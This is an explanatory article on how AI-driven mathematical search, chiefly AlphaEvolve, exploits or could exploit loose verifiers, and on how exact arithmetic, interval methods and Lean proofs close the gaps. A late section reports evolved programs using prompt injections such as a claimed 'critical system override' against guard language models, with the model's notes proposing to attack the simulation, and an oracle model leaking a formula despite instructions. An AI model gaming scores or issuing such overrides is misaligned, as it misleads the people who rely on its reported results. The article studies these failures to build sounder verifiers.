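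Georgiev and colleagues present this rule as a way to stop "naive attempts to cheat" by moving points very close together or far apart. With the rule in place, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, as mathematicians had before, but none in which every vertex is the same distance from four.

### Loopholes closed in advance

For some other problems, the paper describes a precaution but no exploit. Problem 6.54 is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two of them touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the team asked AlphaEvolve to minimise the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs.

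The distance between two lines is hard to compute accurately when they are nearly parallel, because the usual formula divides by the sine of the angle between them. At an angle of 10⁻¹⁰, an error in the sixteenth decimal place of a direction can become an error in the sixth decimal place of the distance. Such lines may also come closest billions of units away. The verifier therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. This rule may reject some valid arrangements with distant contacts, but that only makes the search harder.

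In two hours, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of seven cylinders with a total error of about 10⁻²³, which means that no distance was wrong by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹². This result was plausible because other researchers had already proved that seven is possible. For eight cylinders the error never fell below 0.003, perhaps because there are more contacts to satisfy than useful numbers to adjust. Each axis has four adjustable numbers, but six of the total only move or turn the whole arrangement. That leaves 22 useful numbers for 21 contacts with seven cylinders, and 26 for 28 contacts with eight.

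In Problem 6.58, a single rounding error could have produced a false discovery. The problem is to find how many points in the plane, with no three on a line, guarantee a convex polygon with k corners among them. A set of 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points without such a polygon would raise the known lower bound. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found sets of this size with exactly one convex k-gon. The corners of a convex polygon all turn the same way, and rounding can reverse the computed direction of a turn when three points are almost on a line, so one error could have hidden the only polygon. The verifier prevented this by giving a score of minus infinity whenever two points were too close or three formed too small a triangle.

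For a problem about points that lie exactly on lines, the team avoided rounding by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction ruled out some arrangements, because they don't fit on such a grid.

### Penalties

A verifier can also score invalid constructions and subtract a penalty instead of rejecting them. Georgiev and colleagues found that scores that change gradually often guided the search better than scores that only mark a construction as valid or invalid. But the penalty has to be larger than the amount the violation can add to the score.

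In Problem 6.52, the penalty is large enough that only a valid set can get a positive score. The program must choose a set of numbers from 1 to N so that, for any two of them, the product plus 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The score is the fraction of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that break this rule. Since the fraction is at most 1, even one bad pair brings the score down to zero or below.

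For packings of equal shapes inside a larger copy of the same shape, the paper defines the score as the scale of the larger copy plus the total area of the overlaps, so lower scores are better. It says the team chose the penalty so that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap, but a penalty proportional to the area doesn't guarantee this. Two unit squares need a square container of side 2. If they sit in opposite corners of a container of side 2 − d, they overlap in a square of area d². The score is then 2 − d + d², which falls to 1.75 at d = 1/2. Multiplying the penalty by 100 reduces the false gain from 0.25 to 0.0025 but doesn't remove it, because d is larger than any fixed multiple of d² when d is small enough.

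The code may have used a different penalty from the printed one, and a final check for overlaps would expose such a packing either way. The global-optimization solvers found a slightly smaller packing of the 12 hexagons, which is further evidence that the gain was real.

### A tolerance inside the evolved program

Problem 6.29 asks how far a stack of n blocks of length 1 can lean over the edge of a table. The answer has long been known. It is Hₙ/2, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The team used the problem to test whether generalizer mode could find the formula, and after one or two iterations it did. The right-hand end of block k, counting from 0 at the bottom, was at

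½(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ₋₁) − 2 × FLOAT_TOLERANCE.

The evolved program uses the verifier's tolerance, FLOAT_TOLERANCE, in a way that lowers its score, though finding the constant there looks suspicious. In the best possible stack, the centre of mass of all the blocks is exactly above the edge of the table. The verifier accepted only stacks whose centre of mass was inside the edge by more than the tolerance, so the program moved every block back by twice the tolerance. The top block ends up slightly short of the theoretical maximum.

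The verifier did have a leak that the program could have used. Between the blocks, the tolerance worked in the other direction. The centre of mass of the upper blocks could stick out beyond the block below them by up to the tolerance, which we can call τ. A program that used this at every level could approach an overhang of

Hₙ/2 + τ(Hₙ − 2).

This is more than the true maximum for any stack of four or more blocks. For 100 blocks, the excess is about 3.2τ. The language model's written reasoning refers to the conditions in the scoring function, but the model used the tolerance only to satisfy the strict condition at the table. Searching evolved code for the verifier's constants can therefore flag a legitimate program, and it can miss a numerical optimiser that drifts into the tolerance, since that code may not contain the constants.

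A weakness of generalizer mode is that the score covers only the sizes the verifier tests. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a construction on an n × n grid for all n, but the verifier tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, including the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid, which needs 2,112 tiles. The program's results on other sizes were inconsistent.

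### Surprising results that were right

An unexpected score can also come from a mistake in the mathematicians' expectations. Problem 6.24 concerns polynomials of degree n whose roots z₁, …, zₙ add up to zero. The critical points ξ₁, …, ξₙ₋₁ are the roots of the derivative. The question is for which non-negative numbers α and β the inequality

Σ|ξⱼ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|zᵢ|⁴ + β(Σ|zᵢ|²)²

holds for every such polynomial. A single polynomial can rule out many pairs (α, β). Georgiev and colleagues believed that they knew the exact set of valid pairs, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out everything else. The score was minus the area that remained.

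More area remained than the team had expected. This made the score too low, whereas an exploit makes a score too high. The team examined the polynomials and found that they had overlooked a consequence of their own condition that the roots add up to zero, although a weak search would have been the obvious explanation.

The case n = 5 with β = 0 shows the mistake. The team had expected the smallest valid α to be 3/5. The inequality behind this value is exact only if all the roots have the same size, and in the important case the roots are real. All five would have to be a or −a, but an odd number of such terms can't add up to zero unless a is zero. The best polynomials have two different roots with multiplicities as equal as possible. One example is (z − 2)³(z + 3)². Its critical points are 2, 2, −3 and −1, so

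Σ|ξⱼ|⁴ = 16 + 16 + 81 + 1 = 114 and Σ|zᵢ|⁴ = 3 × 16 + 2 × 81 = 210.

This proves that α must be at least 114/210, or about 0.543, but not that 0.543 is enough. Searching for a worse polynomial and failing to find one doesn't prove that either. Georgiev and colleagues published the corrected bounds as conjectures, and Tang proved them after the first version of the paper appeared.

In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve's scores were correct but easy to overinterpret. The task was to find a set of N numbers, with N about √p for a prime p, that has few different sums and few different products modulo p. In the known constructions, the larger of these two counts is about N^(3/2). AlphaEvolve found sets with a slightly smaller count for p near a billion, but the problem concerns how the count grows as p tends to infinity. After analysing the construction, the team concluded that the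 advantage came from the modest size of N and would become negligible for very large primes.

### When a language model is part of the verifier

At the end of the paper, Georgiev and colleagues describe two experiments in which the evolved programs could call language models. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. The program could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or ask anything of another model that didn't know it.

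This worked well at first. The programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then gave the answers and ten values to the second model, which wrote code to find the formula. But the verifier tested each program on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model for that role. The oracle had instructions never to reveal the function completely, but some questions led it to begin its reply with the formula, for instance by remarking that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. The best programs were then those that extracted the formula fastest.

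The team restricted the oracle to yes or no answers and counted any other reply as yes, so its replies could no longer reveal a formula. The oracle still gave many wrong answers, especially to difficult questions about complicated functions. The resulting programs beat those without access to language models, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Three guards stand in front of them: an angel who always tells the truth, a devil who always lies, and a gatekeeper who tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

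Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always earn $110, based on questions of the form "Would you say yes if I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A?" A liar has to lie about his own lie, so his answer is the same as an honest guard's. In practice the strategy earned only $83 because the cheap models often got such questions wrong, so the verifier's score for a perfect solution was too low.

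| Type of question | Average prize |
|---|---|
| Nested question, first wording | $83 |
| Nested question, two later wordings | $93 and $94 |
| Plain question labelled as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Request to answer as the angel would | $98 |
| Claim of a system error that requires truthful answers | $103 |
| Claim of a "critical system override" that suspends the guard's role | $110 |

The later questions are prompt injections, messages that lead a language model to disregard its instructions, and no longer solve the puzzle. The last one works by turning the devil into an angel. Unlike a numerical optimiser that drifts into an overlap, the language model that devised this exploit described it in its notes, where it proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules.

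Georgiev and colleagues don't report a fix for this exploit. Ordinary code could play the guards without misunderstanding questions or obeying overrides, but the programs would then have to ask questions in a fixed logical notation, and the experiment was meant to use plain English.

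## From late 2025: rational arithmetic, interval arithmetic and formal proof as the final check

Ordinary code rounds its numbers, which matters because some of the 67 problems depend on whether a number is exactly zero or slightly below it. For one of these, Problem 6.11, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both the exploitable floating-point verifier and a slower version that uses rational arithmetic. For other problems, they changed the task to allow an exact check or published numerical candidates that still need a proof.

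### Finding the last sign change

Problem 6.11 concerns an uncertainty principle. Take an even function f with Fourier transform f̂, and let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f and f̂ are both negative at zero, A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be small. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C for every such f. Any such function gives an upper bound on C. Earlier work had shown that C is at least 0.2025 and lowered the upper bound from 0.353 to 0.32831. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves had announced an upper bound of 0.3102 in unpublished work.

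AlphaEvolve looked for functions f(x) = p(2πx²)e^(−πx²), where p is a polynomial from a family that guarantees f = f̂ and f(0) = 0. The exponential factor is always positive, so f(x) has the same sign as p(2πx²). If the last sign change of p is at s, then C ≤ s/(2π). The verifier therefore only has to find the last sign change of p.

The function behind AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.3521 shows why this is delicate. The paper prints three of its coefficients, and the condition f(0) = 0 fixes a fourth. Apart from a positive factor, the polynomial is s · h(s), where

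h(s) ≈ s⁵ − 33s⁴ + 463.33s³ − 3021.61s² + 8830.21s − 9026.08.

The only real root of h is near 2.2126, which gives C ≤ 0.35216. Further out, near s = 5.03, h falls to about 0.8 and rises again. Reducing the size of the second printed coefficient, −0.01159, by about 0.000005, half a unit in its last digit, moves the root left and gives the published bound of 0.3521, but it also lowers the minimum near 5.03 to zero. Any further reduction makes the polynomial negative there, so the last sign change jumps from 2.21 to about 5.03 and the bound from 0.352 to 0.80.

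The best functions touch zero beyond their last sign change, much as the circles in the best packings touch one another. The verifier has to distinguish a function that touches zero from one that dips slightly below it. Double precision is enough for h. The terms near s = 5.03 are as large as 76,000, so their rounding errors are around 10⁻¹¹, far too small to change the sign of a minimum of 0.8.

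It can still fail for a very simple polynomial. Consider (x − 100)² − 10⁻¹³, which is negative within about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of x = 100, and write it out as

x² − 200x + (10,000 − 10⁻¹³).

Near 10,000, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² apart, so the computer stores the last term as exactly 10,000. At x = 100 it then computes 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0 and finds no negative value. Even if the last term were stored exactly, rounding errors of about 10⁻¹² in x² and 200x would hide the dip. If the polynomial had another factor that changed sign at 2, a verifier for Problem 6.11 might report a bound of 2/(2π), or 0.318, instead of the true bound of 15.9. The reported bound would look like an improvement on 0.32831.

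This example is an illustration. Georgiev and colleagues don't report an exploit of this kind on Problem 6.11.

### Counting roots with Sturm's theorem

Sturm's theorem, published in 1829, gives a way to count the real roots of a polynomial p without computing them. It uses a list of polynomials that starts with p₀ = p and its derivative p₁ = p′. The next polynomial, p₂, is the remainder from dividing p₀ by p₁, with its sign reversed. Dividing p₁ by p₂ gives p₃ in the same way, and the process continues until the remainder is zero. For any number a, let V(a) be the number of sign changes along the list p₀(a), p₁(a), p₂(a) and so on, ignoring zeros. If a < b and neither is a root of p, then p has exactly V(a) − V(b) different real roots between them.

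For (x − 100)² − 10⁻¹³, the derivative is 2(x − 100), and the remainder with its sign reversed is 10⁻¹³. The signs are +, −, + at 99, with two changes, and +, +, + at 101, with none, so the polynomial has two roots between 99 and 101. For (x − 100)² + 10⁻¹³, the last entry is −10⁻¹³. The signs then change once at both 99 and 101, so the polynomial has no root in that interval.

If the coefficients of p are fractions, so are all the coefficients in the list, and rational arithmetic gives every sign correctly. To check all x greater than a, the verifier compares V(a) with the number of sign changes among the leading terms, which determine the signs for very large x.

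The verifier needs one more step for roots where p touches zero without crossing, because Sturm's theorem counts them too. In most of the AlphaEvolve runs on this problem, the program set the positions of these double roots. If such a position z is a finite decimal, the verifier can divide p exactly by (x − z)² and apply Sturm's theorem to the quotient. A floating-point calculation could split the double root into two nearby roots with a false dip below zero between them, or lift the polynomial slightly and hide a real dip.

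### The bounds for the uncertainty principle

A function with k double roots has to meet 2k + 1 conditions, including p(0) = 0, which generally requires a polynomial of degree 4k + 2. AlphaEvolve used between 6 and 12 double roots, so the degrees run from 26 to 50.

*NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) certified a bound from the same family of functions, using neural networks and conventional optimisers instead of a language model that rewrites programs. At degree 38, the polynomial's values reach about 10⁶⁹. When Roeling's code evaluated it as a sum of powers, rounding destroyed every digit at the outer double roots and produced false sign changes. Neural optimisation also kept drifting towards functions whose coefficients came from systems of equations that can magnify a relative error by a factor of 10¹⁷ or more, which leaves no reliable digits in double precision. Some of these functions seemed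 to improve the bound, but a higher-precision calculation ruled them out.

Roeling then reformulated the search as a series of linear programs. For a fixed s, the conditions that p is never negative beyond s and that f = f̂ are linear in the coefficients, so a linear program can look for a suitable polynomial. The search repeats this for smaller and smaller s and finds where the best polynomial touches zero. Roeling replaced these positions with fractions, rebuilt the polynomial exactly, divided out the double roots and checked the rest with Sturm's theorem in integer arithmetic. The certificate proves that A(f) can be as small as 0.5725887. Because f = f̂, the bound on C is the square of this number.

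| Double roots | Georgiev and colleagues | Roeling, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.328318 |
| 6 | 0.32831 | – |
| 7 | 0.32800 | 0.327993 |
| 8 | 0.327917 | – |
| 9 | 0.32786 | 0.327858 (certified) |
| 10 | 0.32784 | – |
| 11 | 0.324228 | – |
| 12 | 0.321591 | – |

The two sets of results agree closely where they overlap. The last two AlphaEvolve values are more surprising. The bound fell by less than 0.0005 in total from 6 to 10 double roots, then by 0.0036 with the 11th and another 0.0026 with the 12th. The positions for 11 double roots also include the round numbers 3.5, 5.5, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, which would be unexpected in a finely tuned function. The paper doesn't say which verifier scored these two functions.

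None of this proves an error, and both values are still above the unpublished 0.3102. If the values are correct, they are stronger than Roeling's certified bound. Anyone can check them, because the paper prints the double roots as finite decimals, which determine the polynomials exactly.

### Upper bounds for sphere packing

In Problem 6.13, a single function of a similar kind gives an upper bound on the density of all sphere packings. The function f must be zero or negative at every distance of at least r, and its Fourier transform must never be negative.

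The proof is short when the sphere centres form a lattice, with a smallest distance of r between centres and a volume of v per centre. At every centre except the origin, f is at most zero, so f(0) is at least the sum of f over all the centres. By the Poisson summation formula, this sum equals 1/v times a sum of values of f̂, including f̂(0). None of those values is negative, so the sum of f is at least f̂(0)/v. The number of spheres per unit volume, 1/v, is therefore at most f(0)/f̂(0). Cohn and Elkies proved that the same bound holds for all packings.

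If f rises slightly above zero at some distance beyond r, the first step of the proof fails. A verifier that misses this could accept a bound that is too low and so rule out a packing that exists. In 8 and 24 dimensions, the best possible bound equals the density of a known packing, so any lower score must be wrong. In most other dimensions the best possible bound is higher than the density of any known packing, and a false score between the two would not contradict a known result.

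Georgiev and colleagues needed extended precision and rational arithmetic for this verifier. AlphaEvolve matched Cohn and Elkies's values to four digits in low dimensions and improved on them in higher dimensions. The team describes these results as competitive with similar numerical work but not a new state of the art.

### From sample points to a whole circle

A numerical check can also be reliable without exact arithmetic. Problem 6.28 concerns polynomials of degree n whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. On the unit circle in the complex plane, the average of |p(z)|² is n + 1, and mathematicians want to know how close |p(z)|/√(n + 1) can stay to 1. Odlyzko's computations, which took 30 years of processor time, suggest that for large n the smallest possible maximum of this ratio is about 1.27 and the largest possible minimum is about 0.64.

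The AlphaEvolve verifier sampled |p(z)| at K evenly spaced points, which can miss larger values between them. For example, the polynomial 1 + z − z² has absolute value 1 at z = 1 and z = −1, but √5 at z = i.

As in the grid check for non-negative functions, a limit on the derivative closes the gap. Let M be the true maximum of |p| on the circle and M_K the largest sampled value. A theorem of Bernstein says that the derivative is never larger than nM in absolute value. Every point of the circle is within an arc of length π/K of a sample point, so M ≤ M_K + πnM/K, and therefore

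M ≤ M_K / (1 − πn/K).

Similarly, the true minimum is at most πnM/K below the smallest sampled value. With 1,000 points per degree, the true maximum is at most 0.32 per cent above the sampled one. If the normalised sampled minimum is 0.64 and the maximum is 1.27, the true minimum could be up to about 0.004 lower. With only six points per degree, the same argument doesn't rule out the polynomial being zero somewhere.

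The paper gives K as "6,7", which can hardly be the number of points for polynomials of degree up to 100. It may mean a multiple of the degree. After the search, the team rechecked the polynomials with larger K, which makes a large sampling error unlikely but doesn't bound it. Such an error would matter little, because the results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 and worse beyond that.

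Sturm's theorem can also solve this problem. On the unit circle, |p|² is a polynomial in x = cos θ with integer coefficients. For p = 1 + z − z², it is 5 − 4x², so the maximum of |p| is √5 and the minimum is 1. For a longer polynomial, the verifier can test a rational upper bound c on |p|² by using Sturm's theorem to check that c − |p|² doesn't change sign for x between −1 and 1.

### Points and lines without rounding

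Problem 6.56 concerns how often n points can lie on m lines. For this problem, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational coefficients, so that the verifier could compare integers.

This still allows any arrangement with rational coordinates, because enlarging it can make the coordinates whole numbers. It excludes arrangements that need irrational numbers. The best-known is the Perles configuration, nine points and nine lines taken from a regular pentagon, whose incidences are impossible with rational coordinates. The exclusion matters because some known constructions with close to the maximum number of incidences are grids built from irrational numbers.

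A verifier could admit some of these without rounding. It can store a + b√2 as the pair of rational numbers (a, b), and multiply two such numbers by the rule

(a + b√2)(c + d√2) = (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2.

The number is zero only if both entries of the pair are zero, so the test of whether a point lies on a line stays exact. One would have to choose the irrational number in advance.

On the restricted problem, AlphaEvolve quickly found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid together with the lines that pass through the most grid points. The experiments were still at an early stage when the paper appeared.

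### Proving that a solution is nearby

In other problems, the program finds numbers that nearly satisfy a set of equations, but a small error doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. For example, x = 0 satisfies x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 to within 10⁻¹⁰, but the equation has no real solution.

Interval arithmetic can often settle the question. Suppose we want to prove that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.45, using only the interval from 1.4 to 1.5. Let f(x) = x² − 2. Then f(1.45) = 0.1025, and the slope 2x lies between 2.8 and 3.0 on the whole interval. If we move left from 1.45 by 0.1025/2.8, or about 0.0366, f falls by at least 0.1025 and must reach zero on the way. The solution therefore lies between 1.4133 and 1.45, inside the interval, and it is the only one there because the slope is always positive. Because the slope is at most 3.0, the solution is also below 1.4159.

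This is the interval Newton test. In general, with m the midpoint of an interval X and f′(X) an interval that contains every slope on X, the test computes

N(X) = m − f(m)/f′(X).

If N(X) lies inside X, there is exactly one solution in X. For x² + 10⁻¹⁰ on an interval around zero, the slopes include zero, so the test fails. This is the correct result, because the function has no real zero. With several unknowns, the slope becomes a matrix, and a common version of the test multiplies by an approximate inverse of that matrix instead of dividing. There must be as many equations as unknowns.

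Seven mutually touching cylinders suit this method. They have one more useful adjustable number than they have contacts, so one can fix a number and apply the test to the rest. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's arrangement is accurate enough for techniques like the ones Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai used in their proof. That earlier work took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. AlphaEvolve took two hours, but its arrangement is still a numerical candidate without a proof.

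AlphaEvolve also found nine mutually touching cylinders with different radii. The same method applies in principle, because nine is the largest number of such cylinders for which the degrees of freedom outnumber the contact equations. It would not work directly for eight equal cylinders, which have more contact equations than degrees of freedom.

The same question arises for spherical t-designs, which are finite sets of points on a sphere such that, for every polynomial of degree at most t, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. On a circle, t + 1 evenly spaced points are enough. On the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found candidates with 198 points for t = 19 and 234 points for t = 21, both smaller than the best in the literature. It also found candidates of new sizes between 122 and 130 for t = 15, though these were not records.

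The verifier accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸. The error is a sum of squares, one for each equation that a design has to satisfy, so an individual equation can be wrong by almost 10⁻⁴.

For t = 19 there are 399 equations. The positions of 198 points involve 396 numbers, but three of these only rotate the whole set, which leaves 393. This is fewer than the number of equations, so an exact solution would be surprising without some special structure. If the points come in opposite pairs, all the equations of odd degree hold automatically, which leaves 189 equations and 195 adjustable numbers for the 99 pairs. All the reported sizes are even, which fits such a structure, though the paper doesn't say whether the sets have it. To use the interval test, one would have to build the symmetry into the equations and fix six of the 195 numbers.

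Georgiev and colleagues leave this proof to future work. They suggest using Arb, an interval arithmetic library that is now part of FLINT.

### The Kakeya sets and formal proof

For one construction, the team went as far as a formal proof. A Kakeya set in a finite space contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. The coordinates of the space are the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic modulo p. AlphaEvolve ran in generalizer mode, where the program had to work for many primes.

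In three dimensions it found a set for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

The previous best construction had the same first two terms but a less precise error term. The team gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, which derived the formula for the size and wrote a proof. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, the formula gives 53. A direct count also gives 53, with 9 points in each of the four slices where the first coordinate isn't zero and 17 in the remaining slice.

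A match for several primes made an error unlikely, but it didn't prove the formula for all primes. The team therefore used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to translate the proof into Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, so even a convincing wrong step in Deep Think's argument would have failed. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement describes the intended set, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

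The same approach didn't work in four and five dimensions. For four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction has size

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)),

where the last term means an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed that this error comes from elliptic curves. The number of points on such a curve modulo p varies irregularly from prime to prime, by up to about 2√p around p + 1, so no simple polynomial gives the exact size of the set.

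This removed both checks. Without an exact formula, the team couldn't compare Deep Think's result with the computed sizes, because an unspecified constant can account for any difference over a finite list of primes. AlphaProof couldn't formalise the argument either, because every step had to rest on results already in mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. It had managed the three-dimensional proof because that proof, though long, was elementary. The mathematicians checked the four-dimensional proof by hand, as well as the five-dimensional one, where the error term is O(p^(5/2)).

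### Fast scores and exact checks

The usual compromise is to search with a fast verifier and check the best results with a slow one. Suppose a program has 1,000 seconds to search, a floating-point check takes a thousandth of a second, and an exact check takes ten seconds. The program can test a million candidates with the floating-point check but only 100 with the exact one. If it finds 20 successive records and checks only those exactly, the exact checks take 200 seconds and the search keeps most of its speed.

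An exact check at the end of a search prevents a false claim but can't recover lost time. If the best construction so far is invalid, later programs build on the error, and a valid construction with a lower score may disappear from the population. It is therefore safer to check each new record exactly before the next program builds on it. A faulty fast verifier can also reject good constructions, as Roeling's false sign changes could have done, and checking the survivors won't reveal this.

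Bérczi dealt with the same risk by running about ten separate experiments for each problem, lasting from a few hours to two days, so that he could close loopholes and improve the test cases between runs. He also had the verifier apply random relabellings to the same test case and typically score the program by its worst or nearly worst result, so a program couldn't succeed by exploiting one particular labelling.

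Quick checks are useful but can miss a false result. Roeling also worked on a constant M_k that controls how closely prime numbers cluster. If M_k is above 8 for some k, there are infinitely many groups of three primes within a fixed distance that depends on k. An early neural search near k = 3600 reported a value above 8. The value was below the known upper limit of about 8.19 for this k and stayed stable on a finer grid, but the claim failed when Roeling tried to reconstruct it exactly. The optimiser had moved to a sharply peaked function whose score was too high because parts of the numerical integration used inconsistent scales.

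This is close to what happened in the first AlphaEvolve experiment, except that the score wasn't impossible. Roeling's final system separates search, certification and verification into programs that share no numerical code. For polynomial candidates, the certifier computes huge integers exactly from their remainders modulo many primes. For another family of functions, it uses Arb to enclose the integrals and adds rigorous bounds on everything the numerical calculation leaves out. This second method gave M₃₆₅₅ ≥ 8.000064869, a lower bound that exceeds the threshold by less than 0.0001.

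A failed certificate doesn't prove the original function was useless. Roeling's polynomial certificates couldn't represent the shape that the search near k = 3600 was approaching, so the conversion could have lost some of the value even without a numerical error.

### Certified and unverified bounds in 2026

Several systems now build rigorous arithmetic into the verifier. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a task about Ramsey numbers. The diagonal Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest number of people such that any group of that size contains k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. It grows no faster than about cᵏ, and the best published value of c was 3.7992. GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, proposed an auxiliary function that lowers c to 3.6961.

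The new value depends only on the function at λ = 1, but an inequality has to hold for every λ from 0 to 1. A search is therefore likely to push the function to its limit at other values of λ, so a verifier that tested only sample values would be easy to exploit. The automatic validator instead divides the range into as many as 190 intervals and checks each one with interval arithmetic. Near zero it needs a separate formula. A simple example of the problem is λ − λ², which is never negative for λ between 0 and 0.001. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it treats the two terms separately and gives a range from −0.000001 to 0.001. With smaller intervals, the proof still fails on the one that starts at zero, but it works if the expression is written as λ(1 − λ).

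*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) combines interval arithmetic with formal proof. One AI agent proposes a small improvement to an existing proof, another edits the Lean code, and an evaluator checks the numerical bounds independently. Lean checks the logic but is too slow for large interval calculations, so Arb supplies the numerical bounds, and the final result relies on both.

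Lean certificates have also accompanied recent results on prime gaps. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Roeling reports that later papers lowered this bound to 240, 212 and then 186, the last two with Lean certificates. He considers formal proof a stronger guarantee than his own numerical certificates, which establish only the value of one fixed function, so human readers must still check the rest of the argument.

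Most published bounds have no such certificate. *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*, the public collection that Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao started in January 2026, reviews submissions for plausibility and replicability but doesn't certify them as correct. Its editors warn researchers to check the original sources before relying on a bound. The collection still lists 2.37 as the main upper bound for the moving sofa, with Baek's 2.2195 beside it, marked as minimally verified. A version of the table whose latest listed update is 3 April 2026 still gives 3.7992 for the Ramsey constant and omits the value that passed the automatic validator.
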